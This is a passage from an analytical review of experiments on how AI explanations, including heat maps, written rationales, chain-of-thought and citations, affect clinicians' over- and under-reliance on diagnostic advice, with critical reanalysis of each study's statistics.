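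Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour with further scores. The more detailed explanations were harder to understand than the simplest one and made diagnoses less accurate, but trust stayed about the same.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

With a heat map, the clinician has to work out which features in the highlighted region influenced the model. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda and colleagues tried to remove that step. Their system classified a skin lesion as a melanoma or a harmless mole, named the features a dermatologist would look for, such as an irregular pigment network, and marked where each one appeared.

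The study had three phases and included 116 clinicians. Their balanced accuracy rose from about 66% alone to 72% with the AI's diagnosis, and to about 73% when the explanation was added. The second increase could easily be due to chance, but the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system rose with the explanation. They also tended to trust the system more when its reasons overlapped with their own.

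That last finding is a problem because a clinician who is wrong and sees an AI give the same wrong answer for familiar reasons gains confidence and loses a chance to reconsider. If trust rises but accuracy doesn't, the extra trust hasn't helped the patient. It may still have practical value, because clinicians who distrust a helpful system may stop using it, and the AI's diagnosis without an explanation had already improved their accuracy by about six points.

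In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda and colleagues tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. This time, balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the system that gave explanations than with the one that didn't. The dermatologists fixed their gaze more often on lesions that were difficult or where they disagreed with the system, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

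The two results are compatible, since a true benefit of one to three points would be significant in some experiments and not in others. For one dermatologist, 2.8 points is about half an image out of 16. The gain may also have come from people accepting more advice, right or wrong, as with the invented operator whose RAIR rose while her RSR fell. The eye tracking is more encouraging, because it suggests that dermatologists slowed down when they disagreed with the system instead of simply accepting its advice.

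### Sleep scorers and two standards of correctness

In Kraft and colleagues' own experiment, published in October 2025, only eight professional scorers of sleep recordings took part, but each worked through about 12 hours of recordings. Scorers look for arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that show up in the brain waves, because the number per hour helps doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. An AI model suggested where arousals began. In some conditions the scorers saw only these suggestions, while in others they also saw the model's confidence from moment to moment and the signals that had contributed most to each suggestion.

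Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI to check work they had already done. They measured performance as the scorers' F1 score divided by the F1 score the AI achieved alone on the same recording. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and falsely marked arousals.

| Checking finished work | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
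|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Suggestions and explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The scorers' own result was only about 13% better with explanations. The rest of the 30% comes from the AI doing worse on the recording used in that condition, which raises the ratio. Every scorer had explanations for one patient's recording and none for another's, so even the 13% may reflect an easier recording. When the AI's suggestions were available from the start, scorers did slightly worse with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58), again on different patients.

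The result also depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. The scores above use labels from the clinic that supplied the recordings, and the AI was trained on the same kind of labels. Measured against the clinic's labels, AI help raised the scorers' average from 0.42 to 0.56. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from everyone's unaided scoring of two recordings. Measured against that consensus, the average was 0.57 with and without AI.

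The average stayed the same even though the scorers made many changes. Across those two recordings, each scorer ended up with an average of about 13 more correct arousals and 34 more false ones. They readily added events the AI suggested, particularly when they had explanations, and seldom deleted their own. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers generally couldn't tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones.

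The consensus is also a weak standard. The scorers agreed with one another only a little more than chance would predict, and the consensus includes their own unaided answers, which biases the comparison in favour of their unaided scores. Even so, a clinic that adopted this system because it brought staff closer to the consensus might mostly be teaching them to score like the few people who labelled the training data.

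The scorers rated their trust in the explained AI at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the unexplained AI and 8.4 for confidence in their own manual scoring. All eight called the explanations completely understandable. One scorer said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. With its help, the scorer found 75 of the 76 arousals in the consensus but marked another 236 that weren't in it.

Some scorers also learned about the model from the explanations. The model relied heavily on breathing and pulse, whereas the guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves, and participants noticed that it used different data than they normally do. One was surprised that it marked arousals while the patient was awake, which is an error by definition. A scorer who remembered this could reject such suggestions in future without studying each explanation. The mental-model account predicts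 this sort of learning, although four recordings gave the scorers little time to apply it.

### Whether similar cases work better

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical-image models. Of these, 37 used feature attributions, 11 used example-based explanations and six used concept-based explanations, which refer to features that clinicians recognise. They conclude that example-based explanations gave the most consistently positive results, including in reducing automation bias, while attributions mostly improved clinicians' opinions of the AI.

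Experiments with clinicians provide fairly good evidence about attributions. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept the AI's errors, and just two of these found that they did. Several of the stronger studies, including the one with neurosurgeons, found that heat maps added little beyond the prediction itself.

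The evidence for showing similar cases is much weaker. In the strongest study the review cites, Mertes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people to see either heat maps or an altered image that would have changed the AI's output. The altered images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, as the review acknowledges, and none of those outcomes shows that people caught more errors.

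Federico Cabitza led both experiments with positive results on automation bias, one with 10 clinicians and the other with 16. In the smaller one, clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the larger one, they saw similar past cases, and the review reports that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both experiments changed how clinicians worked with the AI as well as the form of the explanation, so the benefit may have come from having to compare alternatives. Any benefit from showing a heat map for each possible diagnosis might have the same cause.

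The review also counts some evidence against the wrong type of explanation. Gallée and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that included prototypes, which are typical images that the model compares with the present one. The explanations raised six clinicians' confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The review counts this result against attributions, although its own classification lists prototypes as example-based.

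The review also omits the experiments by Jabbour, Prinster and Chanda and their colleagues, all of which were larger than most of those it includes. Prinster and colleagues' result would have weakened the conclusion, because physicians who compared the image with typical examples made less use of right advice and were hardly better at rejecting wrong advice. The experiment with lay people described earlier is not encouraging either, because examples raised RAIR but seemed to lower RSR.

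Study quality makes the comparison harder still. The median study had ten clinicians, and the review rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias (its three risk groups add up to 52 studies instead of 51, so one count is slightly off). Most of those eight tested attributions or similar overlays, and any explanation is likely to look less impressive in a more demanding study. Similar cases have mainly been tested in small studies, which can produce large effects by chance.

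Similar cases may still help clinicians, who compare cases when they reason about a differential diagnosis. A fair test would randomly assign a few hundred clinicians to see similar cases, a heat map or only the prediction. Every group would see the same images, with enough wrong predictions to measure how often clinicians reject them. The experiment should also include concept-based explanations, because the second melanoma study provides better evidence for them than exists so far for similar cases.

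### What a vignette leaves out

Experiments with vignettes can show that an explanation changed clinicians' decisions, because researchers randomly assign who sees it and already know the right answer. On a ward, the clinicians who open the explanation may be the ones who already doubted the AI's output, and the right answer may not be known for weeks.

A drawback of these experiments is that they contain an unusual proportion of AI errors. Half the AI-assisted vignettes in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came from a biased model. A clinician whose AI has been right in the last fifty cases may check the next one less carefully than a participant who has just seen three odd predictions, so experiments of this kind could underestimate over-reliance. They could also overestimate its consequences, because a participant has only the vignette to work from, while a physician on a ward can examine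 the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague before a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong treatment.

The participants also have little at stake. Those in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, whose median age was 34, answered a web survey. They risked no lawsuit and could expect no thanks for their answers, and no other patients were waiting.

Most participants see a new kind of explanation for an hour or less. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust an AI or grew tired of its explanations. Jabbour and colleagues' participants saw only three biased cases each, so they had almost no chance of noticing that the pneumonia score depended on the patient's age. A physician who used the same model for six months might notice this, or might have stopped looking at the heat maps by then.

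## Experiments with clinicians: written explanations and citations

A written explanation can give a reason that clinicians would have to infer from a heat map, and citations let them check the source. Four experiments published between 2024 and 2026 tested how clinicians decide when such text appears beside the AI's answer. Their main results seem to conflict. In two of them, the text increased over-reliance among junior doctors and students. In the third, step-by-step reasoning appeared to help radiologists more than any other format. In the fourth, physicians made both their best corrections and their worst mistakes when they were shown citations.

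### Text against heat maps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 medical students and doctors, mainly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose the images so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

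Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The researchers presented the four conditions as different AI systems, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. The text came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so it described the location and size of findings in hedged language much like a radiologist's.

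Across all 80 images, accuracy was about the same in the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and an average of 63.8% of the time in the other conditions. Some of the paper's effects were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

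Three radiologists had also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation could contain correct information even when the AI's suggestion was wrong. For example, it might accurately describe shadowing in both lungs but wrongly attribute it to bleeding. Explanations did the most harm when they were comparatively accurate but the suggestion was wrong. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

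Participants were also less sensitive to faults in text than in heat maps. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, because only poor heat maps put them off good advice. Readers can see a misplaced patch of colour at a glance, but to find an error in a sentence they have to compare each phrase with the image.

The participants nevertheless preferred text explanations, which had the best average rank of the four versions. Heat maps had the worst, below no explanation. Participants guessed that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the two were equally accurate. A hospital that let these clinicians choose might well have bought the text version, which led to the worst decisions when the AI was wrong.

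Kayser and colleagues recommend combining text with heat maps. When correct suggestions came with good explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations, participants who saw both text and heat maps were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw neither, a difference that remained significant after the correction. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the suggestion, the combination seemed to lower accuracy (by 3.9 points, p = 0.06). The researchers could sort the images this way only because radiologists had already rated everything, and a clinician looking at a new X-ray doesn't know which kind of case she has.

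### The same persuasion for right and wrong advice

Because these participants never answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, the experiment can't show how often text made someone abandon a right answer. Khanna and colleagues recorded answers before and after the advice from 257 students in the clinical years of a medical course at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to give a patient, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each question, they divided 100 points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The more points they put on the right drug, the more money they earned. Half of the students saw an explanation with the advice.

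"Accuracy" in this paper is the average share of points on the right drug, and not the share of questions answered correctly.

| Decisions | Points on the right drug, advice only | Points on the right drug, advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, all students | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, all students | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |

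Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. In the second and fourth rows, which are the closest to RAIR and RSR, the effects were about 14 points in each direction. This fits the Bayesian account, in which readers give extra weight to a fluent rationale whether or not the answer is right.

The table also shows that wrong advice caused most of its harm even without explanations. Students who had chosen the right drug kept an average of only 35.7% of their points on it after wrong advice that gave no reasons. A hospital that removed the explanations would therefore still have a serious problem with over-reliance.

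Because the AI was right in 73% of cases, explanations raised average accuracy by 3.3 points. On these figures, they would raise accuracy for any AI that is right more than 44% of the time. But this calculation gives equal weight to gaining a right answer and losing one, and the loss may matter more when the wrong answer is a drug that harms the patient.

Students also became more certain with explanations when the AI was wrong. On a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly over the five drugs) to 1 (all points on one), their average certainty was 0.84 without explanations and 0.89 with them. Khanna and colleagues worry that a doctor who is sure of a wrong answer won't order another test or ask a colleague. Students could do neither in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether this would happen.

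They also claim that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is that students moved more points after wrong advice than after right advice, and that explanations widened the difference. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because wrong advice contradicts a student's first answer more often than right advice does, so there are more points to move. The loss among students who started with the right drug is better evidence of the same problem.

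### Stating probabilities

Half of the students saw a single recommended drug, and the other half saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues expected the probabilities to make students more careful with wrong advice.

| Points on the right drug | One drug, no explanation | One drug, explanation | Probabilities, no explanation | Probabilities, explanation |
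|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 89.0% | 95.6% | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| AI wrong | 10.4% | 7.3% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations led to a drop of 3.1 points if it named a single drug and 6.6 points if it gave probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that a figure of 70% would otherwise leave. They may be right, but the 3.5-point difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be due to chance.

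Probabilities gave students some protection against wrong advice, but explanations removed nearly half of it. Even among students who saw explanations, those who also saw probabilities put more points on the right drug when the AI was wrong (11.6% compared with 7.3%). However, students who saw probabilities also made less use of right advice. Part of the protection may have come from the second drug rather than the numbers, because the AI's second choice was presumably sometimes the right one.

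These results are less certain because the estimates vary between versions of the paper and between analyses. An earlier version, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, describes the same 257 students and 3,855 decisions but reports a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. It also reports a net gain of 3.2 points, although its own figures imply 1.9. A regression in the later version puts the gain at 6.0 points and the loss at 4.4. Across both versions, the estimated loss stays between 4.4 and 4.9 points, while the estimated gain varies more.

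The paper often calls the participants physicians, but they were students answering exam questions. Khanna and colleagues expect practising doctors to be more susceptible because they are short of time, but doctors could be less susceptible because they know more about the drugs.

Khanna and colleagues extrapolate from this experiment to value explanations at $1.82 billion. They multiply the gain of 3.3 points by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year worldwide and by $11,000 per error, which actually gives about $181 billion. Neither figure means much, because the experiment measured how students at one hospital chose drugs, not how doctors around the world diagnose patients.

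They also argue that explaining advice only to less competent readers would be better than explaining it to everyone. This comparison rests on estimated gains of 4.7 and 3.3 points, not on the dollar figures. With standard errors of 2.1 and 1.3, the estimates are too imprecise to show which policy is better.

### Reasoning steps and lists of diagnoses

The most favourable result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a study of 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing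 from a list.

One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning, in about 60 words. The differential list named five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short argument for or against each. The chain-of-thought explanation gave one diagnosis and the steps that led to it. The last two formats were each about 200 words long.

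| | Standard output | Differential list | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |
| Radiologists' accuracy on matched cases (77.6% without AI) | 89.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |

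The ranges in the third row depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the chain-of-thought group was clearly more accurate than the group without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the standard group and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with lists. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether the AI is right, so they accept good advice and override bad advice.

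The table suggests a simpler reason for much of the difference. GPT-4 wrote new advice for each format, and its answers changed. Counting the first diagnosis, the advice was right on 16 of the 20 cases for the chain-of-thought group, 15 for the standard group and only 13 for the group with lists. Radiologists with chain-of-thought explanations were no better at rejecting wrong advice than those with the standard output. They followed it in 30% of cases, which is within the range for the standard output. Both groups also followed right diagnoses at similar rates, at least when the explanation was also correct (91% and 90%).

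To deal with this problem, Spitzer and colleagues compared the groups only on cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or incorrect in every format. The advantage of chain-of-thought explanations disappeared, and the group with differential lists scored slightly higher. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only eight such cases, and accuracy was so high that the AI was presumably right in nearly all of them. The comparison therefore shows that all three formats helped when the advice was good, but it provides very little evidence about wrong advice.

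Spitzer and colleagues object that matching removes the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. They also report that chain-of-thought explanations keep their advantage in a regression that adjusts for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. But if the formats failed on different cases, some of those cases may have been harder than others, and with only 20 cases, adjusting for correctness can't fully account for differences in difficulty.

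Radiologists followed wrong lists at a surprisingly high rate, given that a list of alternatives resembles the way clinicians reason and should remind them that the first diagnosis could be wrong. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years developed pain in it, and scans showed a mass behind the eye and others in the liver. She had melanoma of the eye, which had spread. The standard output and the chain-of-thought explanation both identified this, but the differential list put a different kind of spreading cancer first and gave four alternatives, none of which was melanoma. The list did include a sound argument that masses in the liver and lymph nodes suggest a cancer that has spread.

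Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so a radiologist chooses among them and stops thinking of others. They cite older research in which people who saw diagrams of possible faults in a machine underestimated how many causes the diagram had left out. This is plausible, but the rates for wrong advice are based on seven cases for the lists, five for the standard output and four for the chain-of-thought explanations. The lists may have been wrong in cases where the mistake was easy to make. The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, so once again it would not have been possible to identify the format with the most over-reliance from their opinions.

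The steps in the chain-of-thought explanations may not have been how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses, given the results of the technical tests.

### Citations as a sign that the answer is right

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians use citations. Chanda also led the two melanoma experiments described earlier. The study's assistant, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the passages are sufficient, and searches up to twice more if they are not. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used. The experiment used Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

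The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They recorded whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and were told to judge that separately from whether they thought the answer was right. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

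Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, it had given the same right answer as the physician, who changed it anyway, perhaps because the passages did not seem to support it.

RAIR and RSR were both close to 64%, which looks like a balanced result. But they differed greatly depending on what physicians thought of the citations:

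| Physician's judgement of the passages | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians usually adopted a correct answer when they saw support for it. When they saw support for a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. With no support shown, they almost always resisted wrong advice but also rejected correct advice two-thirds of the time.

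Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians often mistook a passage on the right topic for one that proves the answer. Suppose a patient with rosacea has persistent redness but no spots, and an AI assistant recommends metronidazole gel. A guideline passage that recommends the gel for rosacea with spots would name the right disease and drug, but it would not apply to this patient. A physician reading quickly might count it as support. Citations can also raise trust when nobody reads them. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay people reported more trust in a language model's answers when these had citations, even ones chosen at random.

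Physicians still had reason to consider whether citations supported an answer. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not.

The physicians under-relied on CORA more often than they falsely relied on it, although the paper's title emphasises false reliance. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 61 of these the physician still didn't reach the right answer. By comparison, physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong. Even where no passage seemed to support CORA, it was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in the table, while the physicians ended up right in 40. On these questions, they would have scored higher by accepting every answer CORA gave. Blind acceptance would still not be a good policy for a clinic, because nobody would catch the wrong answers and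 some of those would do serious harm.

The main limit of the citation results is that the study did not randomise whether the cited passages supported CORA's answer. Physicians judged the passages after seeing that answer, and a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined both to see support and to switch. The citation itself might have had no effect. The RSR figures also rest on only 48 decisions. The upper row has 23 of these, and the 95% interval for its RSR runs from 17% to 53%.

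No group saw CORA's answers without citations, either, so we don't know whether citations made physicians better or worse at resisting wrong advice overall, or how much of the rise in accuracy would have happened without them. Some of the rise may even have come from the chance to think again. On the larger set of questions the sample came from, searching for sources raised Llama-4's own accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the same model without sources might have given most of the same answers.

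The results could differ in a clinic for other reasons. The physicians in the study had to judge every passage before they could continue, whereas a busy physician might notice only that there are three citations. The researchers hid the names of the sources, and a passage might be more persuasive under the name of a well-known guideline. They also used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which were 45% of the original set. On the remaining questions, the citations might have been weaker and the answers worse.

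### Why the results differ

The studies' headline figures use different baselines. The 12.2-point gain for chain-of-thought explanations is relative to radiologists who had no AI, and the 11.8-point gain with CORA is relative to the physicians' own first answers. Both gains include the benefit of the advice itself, so measuring what the text added requires a comparison with similar advice that came with very few reasons or none.

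| Study | Readers | Task | AI right | Text compared with bare advice, all cases | Text compared with bare advice, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Students and non-specialist doctors | Judge one suggested finding on an X-ray | 70% | No clear difference | More agreement when the text was comparatively accurate |
| Khanna and colleagues | Students | Choose one of five drugs | 73% | 3.3 points better | 4.9 points worse |
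| Spitzer and colleagues (chain-of-thought) | Radiologists | Type a diagnosis | 75% to 80% | 7.2 points better, but with more accurate advice | Followed about as often |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians in dermatology | Answer a multiple-choice question | About 86% | Not tested | Not tested |

The experiments' results differ much less on this comparison. Text alone did not make clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice in any of the three experiments that allow the comparison. The results differ mainly in whether text made clinicians worse at this, and in how much it helped them when the advice was right.

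Average results differ partly because the AI systems differed in accuracy. If explanations always had the effects that Khanna and colleagues measured, they would raise average accuracy by 5.2 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, but by only 0.7 points with one that is right half the time. An explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's advice, right or wrong, will look better in an experiment where the AI makes fewer errors. But the AI's accuracy can't explain every difference. The AI systems in the two experiments with students were almost equally accurate, yet text explanations raised average accuracy in only one of them.

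The tasks also gave readers different things to check. As in the atorvastatin example, students could confirm the test results in an explanation but needed the knowledge being tested to judge its argument. In the X-ray experiment, participants could check the image for the shadow that the text described, but only if they could find and recognise it. A heat map may have helped them find it, which is one possible reason text with a heat map did better than text alone when the AI was wrong.

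CORA's readers had the easiest check, because they could compare a highlighted sentence with the answer. The RSR was 92% when they found no support, which suggests that the check was useful. But they were checking whether the passage fitted the answer, and a passage can fit an answer that is wrong for the patient. In the maze experiments, a suggested path that reached the exit without crossing a wall had to be right, whereas few guideline passages settle a case so completely.

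This helps explain why accurate text can mislead. The most harmful X-ray explanations were factually good descriptions attached to wrong findings, and CORA's citations were genuine passages from respected sources. A reader who checked only for false statements would have found little to object to in either, because the error was in the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Spitzer and colleagues' lists don't fit this pattern. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when its explanation was also wrong (80%) than when it was correct (63%), though these figures come from only seven cases.

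The models in these experiments are also no longer the best available. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA with GPT-5 instead of Llama-4, it answered 93.0% of the test questions correctly, though no physicians used that version. Persuasive text would help more on average if the model gave fewer wrong answers, but physicians might be less prepared for the errors that remain.

Expertise is another possible cause. The radiologists rejected most of the wrong diagnoses that came with chain-of-thought explanations, while the students gave most of their points to incorrect drugs when GPT-4o was wrong, even if they had first chosen the right one. But the radiologists also saw different cases, gave a different kind of answer and didn't record a first answer. Each experiment recruited a fairly narrow range of participants, so comparing the experiments can't separate the effect of training from that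 of the task.

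## Experiments comparing experts with less experienced readers

To test whether expertise protects people against a misleading explanation, researchers need to give readers with different training the same cases and advice. The 2025 preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues, reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main results as the preprint.

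### Lay people

Lay participants each judged 12 skin photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of them. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, three similar images or a short written explanation. In the human-first order, they answered alone and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's output. In the AI-first order, they saw the output from the start.

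A classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images, wrote the explanations. The researchers told GPT-4V which label the classifier had assigned and asked it to explain why. Its explanation could therefore match the actual basis for the label only by luck. When the classifier labeled one harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole didn't match.

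Participants were right 69.7% of the time without help. The table shows how their accuracy changed with each kind of help, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

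Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with a bare prediction, text explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference is clear on its own, but text significantly widened the accuracy gap between right and wrong advice (p = 0.03). On these figures, text would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time.

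The losses are larger than the gains partly because participants had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If they would have got 70% right alone on both kinds of image, those who saw text switched to right advice in roughly 44% of the cases where they had been wrong, and to wrong advice in 30% of the cases where they had been right. For those who saw only a prediction, the figures were 28% and 21%. So lay people could partly tell good advice from bad, but text made them follow more of both.

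Almost all of the overall improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, so the AI reduced false alarms but hardly helped people find cancers.

### Physicians with few right answers to lose

The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, most of which showed one of four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease. The AI was right about 79% of the time, so each physician saw two or three wrong predictions. These barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that Xu thinks clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people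 use the explanation to form an opinion.

But without AI, the physicians' first-listed diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, each physician would average about 0.3 right answers on the cases where the AI was wrong. If physicians were as easy to mislead as lay people who saw text, they would give up 30% of those right answers, and their accuracy on these cases would fall by about 3.5 points. Even if all 153 physicians had answered alone first, each explanation group would lose about three right answers. The experiment could not have detected such a small loss, so it can't show that physicians were more resilient than lay people.

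Accuracy scores also fail to capture some over-reliance. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. To measure resilience on such a hard task, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

There is better evidence that these physicians under-relied on the AI. With its help, they listed the right diagnosis first in 33% of cases and among their three diagnoses in about 60%. The AI was right in about 79%, so they must have failed to put its correct diagnosis first in at least 46 of every 100 cases, and left it off the list in about 20. They may have had good reason to hesitate, because they couldn't examine the patient or ask about symptoms. Still, physicians who are reluctant to adopt any advice will avoid some of the AI's errors without being able to recognise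 them.

Zewe also reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. A prediction alone raised the accuracy of the first-listed diagnosis by 25.8 percentage points and a prediction with text raised it by 17.7, but the difference was not significant (the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better). When Xu and colleagues counted all three listed diagnoses, physicians with heat maps improved the most. Text produced the smallest gain on both measures, although it may have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. Among physicians who saw text, the more accurate tended to be more confident (r = 0.49), whereas among those without AI, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy (r = 0.08).

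### Students and full deference

The comparison between physicians and the 320 students is fairer, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI did. After adjustment for self-rated knowledge of skin disease and other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants who rated their knowledge of skin disease more highly were also less likely to be deferential.

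This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but the "deferential" label depends on skill as well as deference. For example, a physician who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance of being wrong on every one of the two or three cases where the AI is wrong. She would then be labeled deferential if she got any other case right. A more skilled physician who also ignored the AI would be less likely to be labeled deferential.

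The same problem also affects the study's finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI. People who get most cases wrong are more likely to meet the definition of deferential, whatever they think of the AI. Xu and colleagues take the finding to mean that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, which may still be true.

Medical knowledge may not be the only protection against deferring to an AI. Participants also answered three short puzzles in which the first answer to come to mind is usually wrong, such as working out how long a patch of mould that doubles daily takes to cover half a loaf. Physicians and students who did better on these were less often deferential, perhaps because they are more inclined to question first impressions, including those from an AI.

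### Seeing the AI first

Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher in the AI-first order than in the human-first order, but the difference was not significant, according to the paper's supplement. The 153 physicians were divided between eight combinations of explanation and order, about 19 in each on average, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. Columbia DBMI nevertheless presents it as a weak point in physicians' resilience. Among lay people, the share was 8.4 points higher on average in the AI-first order, which was also not significant.

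Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders for both groups. But participants in the AI-first order had to reconsider every case with the AI's output hidden, which few workplaces would require. This step may have reduced the effect of seeing the AI first. The order may well matter, but this experiment provides only weak evidence about it.

### Radiologists at different levels of experience

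*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that tested 27 radiologists on a task they knew well. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten images, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

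*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. They read each scan with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. The table compares the results by the readers' experience.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | The same scans with a false AI finding |
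|---|---|---|---|---|
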